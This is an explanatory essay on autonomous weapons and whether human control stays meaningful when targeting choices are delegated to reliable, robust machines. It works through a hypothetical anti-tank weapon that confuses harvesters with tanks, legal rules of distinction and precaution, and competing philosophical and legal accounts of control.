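# Human control of autonomous weapons and whether robustness can make delegated control meaningful

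## What are autonomous weapons, and who controls them?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles or to hunt enemy radars. Governments, lawyers and philosophers have argued about these weapons for well over ten years, at the United Nations and elsewhere, mostly about human control. A soldier who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose the target or the moment of attack, as a soldier firing a rifle does, yet the law still treats the attack as something that people do and must answer for. Many states and campaigners therefore demand "meaningful human control", but they disagree about what it requires. One proposal is that people can keep such control while delegating the later choices to a machine, provided that the machine is reliable, stays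 reliable when conditions change or an enemy interferes, and detects when it lacks information it needs.

### Selecting and attacking

Here, a weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets itself, regardless of how advanced it is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, calls selecting and attacking targets the critical functions. In the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), selecting covers searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking covers any use of force against it. A missile that steers itself to coordinates chosen by a pilot is therefore not autonomous, even if its navigation is advanced, while a landmine comes close to being autonomous without having a computer.

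People who launch an autonomous weapon give it a general target profile, such as a radar signal of a certain frequency, and the weapon strikes anything around it that matches. They do not know which object it will hit, or exactly where and when. According to the ICRC, this lack of knowledge distinguishes autonomous weapons from all others, including missiles that take hours to reach a target someone chose.

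The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States, contains nearly the same definition. It counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not.

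That distinction can become unclear during a mission. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is no longer clear that an operator selected the targets, and the directive's wording does not settle this.

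The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) began with a draft about weapons that "select and engage" targets. Whether to add "identify" became one of the most debated issues of its September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Each extra function narrows the definition, because a weapon must perform all of them on its own to qualify. By December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) read "identify, select, and engage". Under the same draft, a weapon still meets the definition if a human has set its target parameters beforehand. The wording that the group agreed in 2026 covers weapons able to perform all these functions "in a way that results in loss of life".

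Some definitions are much narrower. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that it had no such weapons and planned none. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard require an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that a definition of this kind settles the debate in advance by making every autonomous weapon illegal, since a weapon that rewrites its own workings could never be tested well enough to be fielded lawfully. They find the usual definition too broad for most purposes, since it includes landmines and decades-old missile interceptors, but they keep it as a base to which more specific terms can be added. The broad definition is the better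 starting point for a question about control because it specifies the one fact that causes the difficulty, that no person picks the individual target, and leaves open whether people can be in control anyway.

### In, on and off the loop

People often describe the human role by its position relative to a loop, the machine's cycle of sensing, processing and acting. With a person *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack until that person approves. With a person *on* the loop, the weapon can attack by itself, but the person watches and can override it. With people *off* the loop, nobody can intervene after launch.

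Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, are an example of the first position. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. In automatic mode, air-defence systems such as the American Patriot put people on the loop. The system picks out an incoming missile and fires at it unless the crew steps in. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is an off-the-loop weapon. It loiters in the air until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it.

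Only the second and third arrangements make a weapon autonomous under the American definition, and which arrangement applies depends as much on how an army uses the weapon as on how engineers built it. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator *on* the loop, but by Just Security's account the drone can fly the whole mission cycle by itself. Human approval is a matter of procedure, which could be changed. The loop terms are also informal. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, pointed out that "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, although many people believe the policy requires one.

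Decision-support systems recommend targets or actions to a person who formally decides, and do not fire weapons themselves. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, MetaConstellation, from the software company Palantir. It merges data from satellites, radars and other sensors, detects vehicles and buildings in the images, and alerts users when conditions they have set are met. Every regional command of the US military was using another Palantir product, the Maven Smart System, by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

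The boundary matters legally because rules for autonomous weapons may not cover software that only advises. A House committee therefore plans to extend the American directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The technical difference is small. The same recognition software can draw a box around a tank on an analyst's screen or, as part of an autonomous weapon, send a signal to a warhead.

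### One attack, from the order to the strike

Suppose an army has an anti-tank weapon that an aircraft releases over a fixed area of farmland. The weapon stays active for a fixed time and then disarms itself. It carries radar, microphones and ground vibration sensors, and when their combined signals match the profile of a tank, it fires a charge at the vehicle. It has no radio link, so nobody can call it back. The sensors easily distinguish tanks from cars, which are light and quiet. Heavy farm machinery is harder to distinguish from tanks. The weapon sometimes classifies a combine harvester as a tank because the harvester contains a lot of metal, has a big diesel engine and shakes the ground.

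This is an off-the-loop autonomous weapon. People have chosen a type of target, a place and a period, but no particular vehicle. Although its targets are objects, it is also lethal because tanks have crews.

Military planners often divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. This weapon carries out the first five itself, within minutes or seconds. The human decisions come earlier, and several people share them.

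The first decisions may come years before the war. In the United States, senior defence officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Designers choose the sensors, write the target profile and set the threshold, which is how close a match must be before the weapon fires. Lowering the threshold makes the weapon hit more tanks but also more harvesters. An engineer who has never heard of this valley may therefore have already made the choice that matters most to its farmers. Testers then measure how the weapon performs, and the Department of Defense wants those tests to include realistic surroundings and an enemy who adapts. The results cover only the conditions the testers thought to try, so if they never drove a harvester across the test range, they won't have measured how often the weapon mistakes one for a tank.

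Once the war has begun, political leaders order the campaign and set its aims, and they or their senior officers approve the rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when troops may use force. A commander learns that an armoured column will probably cross the valley at dawn. The commander decides whether to attack, chooses this weapon over artillery or a piloted aircraft, and sets where and for how long it may operate. The commander also has to consider whether anyone will be harvesting there at dawn, because no one later in the sequence can. An operator enters the settings, checks that the weapon is working and releases it. The weapon then selects and attacks targets itself. In the sixth step, people assess the attack, if they can get a drone or a patrol into the valley to look.

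Nobody in this sequence decides to destroy that particular vehicle. Only the commander knows the valley, and the designer may be the only one who knows the threshold. The ICRC distinguishes human control during development, at activation and during operation. Here, people exercise control only in the first two stages, and those people may never meet.

### Three rules of the law of war

The law governing the conduct of hostilities places duties on these people and their states, not on the machine. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions states that law most fully. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its directive on autonomous weapons requires compliance with the law of war, which includes versions of the same three rules.

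*Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. It also forbids weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited. A harvester is a civilian object, and its driver is a civilian. One mistaken strike does not by itself show that a weapon is unlawful, since soldiers make honest mistakes too, but a weapon that could not tell harvesters from military vehicles would be hard to defend on land where both are present.

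*Proportionality* applies when the target is legitimate. It prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. For example, a tank parked against an occupied farmhouse is a legitimate target, but whether destroying it justifies the danger to the family inside the house depends on the tank's importance to the battle at that time, which the weapon's sensors cannot measure.

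Under the duty to take *precautions in attack*, planners must do everything feasible to verify that targets are military, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If nobody can recall the weapon, either people must meet this last duty beforehand through the limits they set, or the weapon must stop itself when the duty requires it. The ICRC doubts that a commander can meet these obligations without being able to foresee what the weapon will do once it is active.

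### Reliability, robustness and missing information

Supporters of delegation reply that good engineering can supply the foresight. They have at least three properties in mind, and a weapon can have one without the others.

*Reliability* is how often a system does what it is meant to do under stated conditions. The ICRC distinguishes it from predictability, the ability to tell what will happen in a particular case. A landmine may be very reliable, going off every time something heavy enough presses on it, even though the person who laid it cannot tell whether a soldier or a child will step there. A measure of the anti-tank weapon's reliability has to count both the tanks it misses and the other things it strikes. The American directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so a weapon that never fires would not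 meet the definition.

*Robustness* is how well reliability holds when conditions differ from those of design and testing, or when an enemy interferes. The weapon might classify 99 vehicles in 100 correctly on a dry test range. In the valley, rain has softened the soil and changed how vibrations travel, and the enemy has set up loudspeakers that play recorded tank engines. If the weapon classifies only 80 in 100 correctly there, it was reliable on the range but is not robust. A cruder weapon that scores 80 on the range, in the rain and among the loudspeakers would be robust but unreliable, because it misclassifies one vehicle in five in all three conditions.

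*Awareness of missing information* is a system's ability to detect that it lacks information it needs for a sound decision, and to act on that. It doesn't require consciousness, and even a petrol pump that shuts off when its sensor fails has a little of it. If mud blocks the microphones, one version of the weapon might continue with radar and vibration alone and report a tank with the same confidence as before, while another detects that the sound data are missing and holds its fire. An army may consider the second version less reliable because it lets more tanks pass, but only that version has awareness of missing information. Robustness doesn't guarantee this awareness, because a weapon could be right 99 times in 100 in every kind of weather and still give no sign that anything was different the one time it was wrong.

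Engineers can build in some of this. The ICRC describes fail-safe mechanisms that deactivate a system when it malfunctions or meets an unknown environment. The Department of Defense requires a weapon to break off an engagement, or get further instructions from an operator, if it cannot keep the engagement within the intended time and area. A weapon without a radio link can only break off. A blocked microphone is also relatively easy to handle, because the machine can check that part for faults. But none of the three sensors would register that a family is sheltering behind the tank or that its crew is trying to surrender, so the weapon could miss either with no fault to detect.

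The ICRC holds that any autonomous system is, by definition, to some degree out of human control. The anti-tank weapon is less under human control than most, and people have done everything they will do to shape its attack before it reaches the valley. If nobody can intervene after release, what would give people control over the attack?

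## What makes human control meaningful?

Richard Moyes, who runs the British disarmament organisation Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 while criticising British policy. A year earlier, the organisation had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. *Killer Robots* (Article 36, 2013) made that ban part of a wider demand that international law oblige states to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. Planners and operators would need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the likely effects, and the reasons for treating a particular object as a target. A person would have to take a positive step to start the attack, and those who weighed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the outcome. Article 36 (2014) added that the law of war already presupposes human control over when, where and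 how people use weapons, and asked states to make this explicit before autonomy eroded that control.

Moyes deliberately left the word "meaningful" open for states to negotiate. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) had already described such a person, who fires every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. This person is in the loop by any definition, so being in the loop is not enough for control. The accounts below differ over what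 the person lacks.

### Knowing enough to decide

Roff and Moyes list four elements that strengthen human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the surroundings. A person should act while that information is still current, and timely intervention should remain possible afterwards. People should also be accountable to a certain standard. Roff and Moyes allow that another system or process could intervene instead of a human, and that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. They leave how much of each element is enough as a political decision. But they insist that good technology cannot secure control by itself, because control also depends on what people want to achieve and what else is in the area.

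Roff and Moyes also explain why human control should apply to each individual attack. Because the First Additional Protocol places its duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", they infer that people must exercise judgment over each attack at the tactical level, where legal questions about a particular target and its surroundings arise. A general does not control the attacks within a campaign just by ordering the campaign, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next until a person orders it to. As an attack becomes wider, its commander can know less about any part of it.

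Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, take a different starting point, namely the weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers to find it, and then a computer guides the missile. The pilot looks a little like the button-presser. The difference, they argue, is that the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge about the weapon, the target and the situation, and judges whether this engagement is lawful. They derive three conditions:

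1. Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon effectively controllable, and its operators have proper training.

None of these conditions requires that the weapon can be recalled. Horowitz and Scharre accept "fire and forget" weapons, which nobody can recall after launch, because trained operators understand how the weapons behave in a given environment and what their limits are. The conditions also don't require any one person to know everything. A pilot may bomb a target that others chose, and each person is responsible for their own part.

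Roff has since defended a similarly broad view in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL). Roff writes that control has always meant the processes and rules by which people govern the use of force, and never a physical hold on the weapon, which an archer loses once the arrow is released. Military officers routinely delegate authority, and Roff thinks the real dispute is about which delegations are permissible.

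The precedents give less support to autonomous weapons than they may seem to. A pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft has picked that aircraft, and the missile reaches it soon afterwards. The autonomous anti-tank weapon waits for a vehicle that nobody has picked, and the commander's information gets older during the wait. Missile defences are a closer precedent, since no person picks each incoming missile as a target, but they usually have people on the loop.

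Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to turn such lists into something a commander can follow. Kwik, a legal scholar, collected what states, organisations and academics had proposed between 2013 and 2021 and arranged the common elements in the order of a military decision. The first is *awareness* of how the weapon works, what is in the area, and how the two will interact, including anything the enemy may do to fool the weapon. Next is *weaponeering*, the choice of whether to use this weapon at all, which Kwik considers the most powerful form of control. *Context control* covers limits on targets, area and time, and measures such as closing a road to civilians. *Predictability* and *accountability* result from doing all this properly. A commander can compensate for a shortfall in one element by strengthening another. For example, a commander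 who doesn't fully understand the anti-tank weapon's classifier could restrict the weapon to a single field for ten minutes.

Kwik found little open resistance to most of these elements, but the sources split over whether a live link to the weapon is necessary. Some call real-time human participation fundamental, while others reject it as a legal requirement. Kwik leaves the question open, so the framework gives no final answer for a weapon without a radio. Because Kwik gave every proposal equal weight, the survey can show what people agree on but not whether it is enough for meaningful control. The framework also covers only the operational phase, so the engineer who set the anti-tank weapon's threshold is relevant only because the commander ought to know what the threshold does and reject the weapon if its settings cannot be made safe for this valley.

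### Responding to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, draw on the philosophy of free will to explain what makes control meaningful. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that responsibility requires *guidance control*, which people can have even if prior causes fully explain their actions. The process in a person that leads to an action must respond to reasons across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, and it must be the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may recognise a strong reason to help a neighbour in trouble outside but still be unable to leave the house, because the process that governs their behaviour does not respond to that reason. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons perfectly well, but those reasons are another person's.

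Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both requirements to it. Their *tracking* condition requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond demonstrably and verifiably to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however much hardware and software separates a person from the effect. Their *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and to understand that others may legitimately hold that person to account for those effects.

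To say what tracking involves, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which uses "if it were" statements. For the anti-tank weapon, these would be:

- if the vehicle were a tank, the weapon would classify it as a tank;
- if the vehicle were not a tank, the weapon would not classify it as a tank.

Both must hold across a wide variety of possible surroundings, not only those that occurred. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures it was trained on. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A system can therefore score perfectly and still fail at tracking if the right feature and the wrong one always appear together in the test. They do allow machines that work with probabilities,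 and accept that someone must set a reasonable threshold for how reliable the response has to be.

Tracking also covers moral reasons. The system should behave differently if the commander's reasons were different, and recognising tanks is only part of that. A commander might spare a tank parked against an occupied farmhouse to protect the people inside, but the anti-tank weapon cannot respond to that reason.

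Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition because no one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Much the same problem arises with the anti-tank weapon if the designer knows about harvesters and the commander doesn't.

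The account allows control to reach across time and distance, so it leaves room for delegation and does not require a human decision shortly before the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nevertheless judged in 2018 that existing robots could not meet the tracking condition on an unstructured battlefield without supervision. The account also has an awkward consequence, which they partly accept. Suppose two commanders release the same weapon over the same valley while farmers are harvesting. One wants to hit only tanks, but the weapon does not respond to that reason. The other doesn't care what happens to the farmers, and the weapon does everything this commander wants. On this account, only the callous commander has meaningful control. This is sensible as a description of guilt, since the callous commander has plainly committed a deliberate wrong, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven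 say outright that control is necessary for good conduct but not sufficient. But it would be perverse as a rule for deciding which weapons to allow. To use the account for that purpose, the law would first have to fix whose reasons count, which the definition permits because the relevant reasons may be those of legislators.

### Keeping a person near the strike

*Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) identifies three roles for the human controller. As a *fail-safe actor*, the person prevents a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. As an *accountability attractor*, the person makes it legally possible to hold someone responsible for a violation. As a *moral agency enactor*, the person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. A better machine might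 need a human fail-safe less often, but it could not take over the last role, which requires a human to decide however well the machine performs.

They then grade weapons by a scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- L1: a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- L2: a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- L3: a program selects the target and a person must approve.
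- L4: a program selects and attacks, and a person can override it.
- L5: a program selects and attacks according to goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

In their view, no single level suits every weapon. At L5, people can confine the weapon to a "box" of area, time and target type, but civilians may enter the box after launch. At L4, the machine may act too fast for people to supervise it meaningfully, and people who can only override tend to trust the machine too readily. L3 has a similar weakness, because the person only accepts or rejects what the program proposes. Yet requiring L1 or L2 for every weapon would outlaw missile defences that states have long accepted.

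They propose L1 or L2 as the default for every weapon, with exceptions only by international agreement. Each exception would specify the level at which people can still fulfil all three roles. L3 might be enough for targets chosen in advance, or on the high seas, where the person approving an attack can still check whether anything has changed. L5 is incompatible with meaningful control unless the area and period are so narrow that every targeting decision is "entirely and reliably traceable to human operators".

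### Five verdicts on one weapon

If the testers never drove a harvester across the range, and the commander knows only that the anti-tank weapon did well there, the commander's control isn't meaningful on any of the five accounts. The commander knows more than the button-presser, but doesn't know whether the weapon would attack a harvester, and the farmers' safety depends on that.

The accounts differ once the commander is well informed. Suppose the test report describes the problem with harvesters, a patrol has just found the fields empty, and the commander limits the weapon to one stretch of the valley for one hour. A farmer could still arrive after the commander releases the weapon.

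| Account | Meaningful control? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes | The decision is informed and lawful on what the commander knows, and recall is unnecessary |
| Kwik | Yes, unless a live link is necessary | Awareness and limits are in place, but the need for a link is unsettled |
| Roff and Moyes | Unclear | This is one attack with good information, but only a timer can end it early enough to matter |
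| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Probably not, unless the army keeps farmers out | If a harvester came, the weapon might well fire at it |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Almost certainly not | The weapon is at L5, and an hour in a valley is probably too wide a box |

The disagreement is about the farmer who arrives late. By Horowitz and Scharre's conditions, the commander decided properly and the farmer's death would be an accident, as it could be with artillery. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think it matters what the weapon would do if a farmer came, even if none does. Their verdict could change if the army closed the valley, even if the weapon stayed the same. They similarly suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want someone to approve the strike, because closing the valley protects the farmer but leaves the decision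 about the tank's crew to the machine.

### Is the individual-attack condition a ban in disguise?

Critics suspect that meaningful human control was never meant to be a standard autonomous weapons could meet. Horowitz and Scharre observe that many who proposed the standard also wanted a ban and thought such weapons were unlikely to meet it. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that campaigners cited the difficulty of establishing such control as a reason for a ban. Roff recalls that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", designed to bring states to negotiations on a prohibition. Article 36 (2016) insisted that it had always offered the concept to structure the debate, not to settle it. Other campaigners openly sought a ban. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*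 (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), defines fully autonomous weapons as weapons that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control, so requiring such control amounts to banning the weapons.

The stronger part of the objection, which doesn't depend on motives, is that the requirement would prohibit weapons that almost everyone accepts. By Horowitz and Scharre's count, at least 30 countries defend ships, vehicles or bases with supervised systems that, like the Patriot in automatic mode, need no approval for each shot. They argue that any definition that outlaws such systems is impractical and fails to capture what is new about autonomy. They mainly criticize a standard proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics. It required full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly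 aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, and that even weapons as old as the thrown rock can't be stopped once released.

Article 36 sets a milder condition. From the beginning, it allowed one attack to include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon undertakes multiple attacks that each need timely consideration. A crew that switches on its ship's Phalanx, an automatic anti-missile gun, as a salvo approaches has ordered one attack on several objects, but if it leaves the gun on all night in case anything comes, it has not considered each attack. The gun's defensive purpose doesn't change this, because the law of war counts violence against an adversary as an attack, whether offensive or defensive.

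If defenders counted the whole night as one "attack", a month of hunting tanks across a province might count as one too, and the condition would restrict very little. Roff and Moyes warn against broadening the term this way, but concede that the law does not define how long an attack may last or how far apart its targets may be.

An explicit exception is the better answer. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow L4 for purely defensive systems aimed at objects, such as Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome, because requiring a human decision on every incoming rocket would put the people under attack in serious danger. ICRAC's 2014 statement had treated such defences as a separate class because they repeat a few set actions in predictable, uncluttered surroundings, under constant human watch, with little risk to civilians. These reasons do not apply to the anti-tank weapon, since tanks have crews, farmers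 work on the farmland, and an army that waits for approval usually misses a chance to attack rather than losing a ship.

The exception needs careful limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not extend it to systems that protect armoured vehicles when many civilians are nearby. Some air defences also engage piloted aircraft. Horowitz and Scharre note that American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing the pilots.

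With such exceptions, the individual-attack condition does not ban missile defence, but it does threaten other weapons already in service. The Harpy is offensive, and the version Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss can search an area for hours, and civilians may enter that area during the search. Under their default, it would be unlawful unless states agreed to exempt it. They reported in 2020 that the United States and Russia opposed any international regulation of autonomous weapons, so states would struggle to agree on a list of exceptions. Defenders of the condition should therefore openly defend it as a partial ban.

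### Knowledge, influence and responsibility

The conditions concern knowledge, influence and responsibility. Those about *knowledge* are accurate information for the user, awareness of the weapon and its surroundings, enough understanding to judge the attack lawful, and the part of tracing that requires someone to grasp what the system can do. Those about *influence*, or the power to shape what happens, include the positive step that starts an attack, the choice of weapon, the limits on it, a fresh order for each attack, and the chance to intervene. Tracking belongs mostly in this group because it concerns whether people's reasons make a difference to what the weapon does. Those about *responsibility* are accountability, the part of tracing that requires someone to accept that others may blame them, and the last two of Amoroso and Tamburrini's roles. Horowitz and Scharre's third condition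 concerns both knowledge and influence, because testing gives people knowledge while design and training give them influence.

Reliability helps most with the commander's knowledge. A commander who knows how often the weapon mistakes a harvester for a tank can judge an attack better, although an average error rate is little help in identifying the one vehicle beside the farmhouse. Reliability has a mixed effect on the commander's influence. A reliable weapon carries out the commander's choices more faithfully, but if refugees reach the road ten minutes after the release, the commander cannot call off a weapon that has no radio, and it will still strike the tank among them.

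Greater reliability may weaken human control by making it harder to hold commanders responsible. A commander has better grounds for trusting a weapon that rarely errs, and therefore a better excuse when it kills a farmer by mistake. This is one source of the worry about responsibility gaps. The importance of reliability also depends on why people want human control. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish people who see it as a way to ensure that attacks comply with the law from people who see it as a separate requirement, which even a perfectly lawful weapon could fail to meet. A sufficiently reliable weapon might satisfy the first group. Those in the second group who object to a machine deciding whom to kill would object just as much if it never made a mistake.

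## Can people control an attack by limits set before launch?

Nobody can call back the anti-tank weapon once the aircraft has released it, so any control over its attack has to come from decisions people made earlier. The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks these can be enough. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood 2026), published online in November 2025, accepts that every weapon should be under meaningful human control, but denies that anyone must watch or approve the attack while it happens. Wood argues that people can shape nearly everything the weapon can do before they launch it. Wood assumes that they act in good faith, since no rule about control would restrain an army that ignores rules.

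### Narrowing what the weapon can do

The argument starts from everything that a weapon might conceivably do after release. Each limit removes some of those possibilities.

The crudest limits are built into the hardware. A weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. A timer that disarms the weapon after an hour is a similar limit. Unless something breaks, these limits hold however badly the weapon classifies what it detects.

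*Operational limits* restrict where and when people use the weapon. Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon with the same sensors and weakness as the one in the valley. An army could keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when tanks are still out but farmers are not. The weapon would then encounter fewer harvesters, though it would be no better at recognising them.

*Targeting parameters* are the rules by which the weapon matches an object to its target profile. Users can require a match from the radar, microphones and vibration sensors before the weapon fires, raise the confidence level required to fire, or load a list of markings that identify objects it must not strike. On soft ground, where even a tank causes little vibration, they might switch off the vibration sensor. Where tanks and bulldozers mix, they might add a camera and require a match from that too. The threshold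 is then chosen by someone who knows the local conditions instead of an engineer.

These limits leave only a small set of possible results, which the user has foreseen. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and sends a weapon that can do so, the weapon hits each vehicle because the soldier willed it. Wood calls a machine used like this a *will-extending system*. It carries out a process that a person chose and makes no decisions itself.

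The user must also be competent, since releasing the weapon does not by itself count as control. Competence means knowing the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and knowing which further limits would narrow the results. A commander who does not know that the weapon confuses harvesters with tanks fails this test, so Wood agrees with the stricter accounts that this commander lacks control.

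### The thermostat and the grenade

Wood disagrees with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who hold that a system under meaningful control must respond to the relevant moral reasons. Wood's counterexample is an office thermostat set to 72°F. A colleague who may fall ill in a cold room is coming to visit, so the owner has a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat cannot respond to that reason. In Wood's next version, a more sophisticated thermostat estimates how warm the owner feels and cools the room because the owner has put on a thick sweater. Wood also supposes that the owner can change the setting only early in the morning. The colleague still suffers because the owner forgot to plan for the visit, and Wood describes this as a neglected duty, not a loss of control.

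The second comparison is a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The grenade cannot tell fighters from civilians. The soldier knows that civilians might be inside and judges that the danger from the enemy justifies the risk. If a civilian dies, few people would say that the soldier had no control over the grenade. Wood adds that someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air also controls the rifle, and uses that control criminally. If uncertainty about where bullets land were enough to remove control, a gust of wind would remove it too.

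These examples show that control requires neither certainty nor the power to recall, but they are less convincing about control over long periods. The grenade explodes within seconds, in a building that the soldier is looking at. The thermostat runs all day without instructions, but its mistakes are usually mild, and in most offices someone can correct them. The anti-tank weapon is deadly like the grenade, but it operates unsupervised for a long time like the thermostat. Wood concedes that a longer gap between release and strike requires more precautions, and that responsible use requires narrow limits on area and time, but offers no way to work out how narrow those limits should be.

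### Who makes the rules

Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* (The Conversation, 2016). In the *policy loop*, someone sets the rules about what to attack. In the *firing loop*, a person or machine applies those rules to a particular target. The usual terms "in, on or off the loop" describe only the firing loop. An anti-tank mine has people in the policy loop, because they chose what sets it off, but not in the firing loop. A Patriot battery that waits for its crew to press a button has people in both loops.

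Wood holds that the policy loop is the one that matters. Welsh also wanted people in both loops wherever the pace of battle permits, and a ban in advance on weapons that make their own rules. Missile defences must fire within seconds, but a weapon that may lie in a valley for an hour before a tank appears could often wait for a person's answer, if it had a working radio. Welsh's distinction between the loops therefore explains what kind of control the commander has in the valley, but does not show that it is enough.

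The two nearly agree on weapons that make their own rules. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field and says armies probably should not use them at all. If a weapon revises its target profile after release, it no longer follows the rules people gave it, and a commander who studied the old profile can't foresee what the new one will match. This exclusion fits awkwardly with the improved thermostat, which Wood allows to get better at its task through machine learning, apparently while in use. The example would support the argument better if the device had finished learning before the owner installed it.

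Wood contrasts will-extending systems with *will-offloading* ones, through which people hand over their judgment. The main example is decision-support software. Anyone who releases an autonomous weapon must first think about the targets, bystanders and limits, and can change the plan until release. With decision support, the recommendation comes first and the person reacts to it. If people defer to the recommendation, Wood argues, they control nothing, even though they formally make every decision. An off-the-loop weapon could then be under firmer human control than a system in which a person approves each strike.

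Wood accepts that not all decision-support software has this effect, and how often people defer to it is an empirical question. The contrast is also less clear in practice than in the argument, because the commander in the valley may have relied on such software to predict the column's route and to report that the fields were empty. In that case the commander had already handed over to software part of the judgment that the weapon was supposed to extend.

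### Directives written in advance

Wood says little about how an army could show that a commander foresaw the results. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes using a document called the *advance control directive*. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they want if they become unable to decide. In both cases, a person decides in advance about a situation in which they will not be able to intervene.

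The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is accountable for each function. Before signing it, the commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. Devitt would have the simulator slow down a cyber defence that reacts faster than people can think, so that they could judge each step, and speed up a long undersea patrol, so that they kept paying attention. A commander who received only some of the relevant facts would not have validly authorised the mission, just as a misled patient has not validly consented to treatment. With the directive and rehearsal, an investigator could check whether the commander met Wood's demand for competence.

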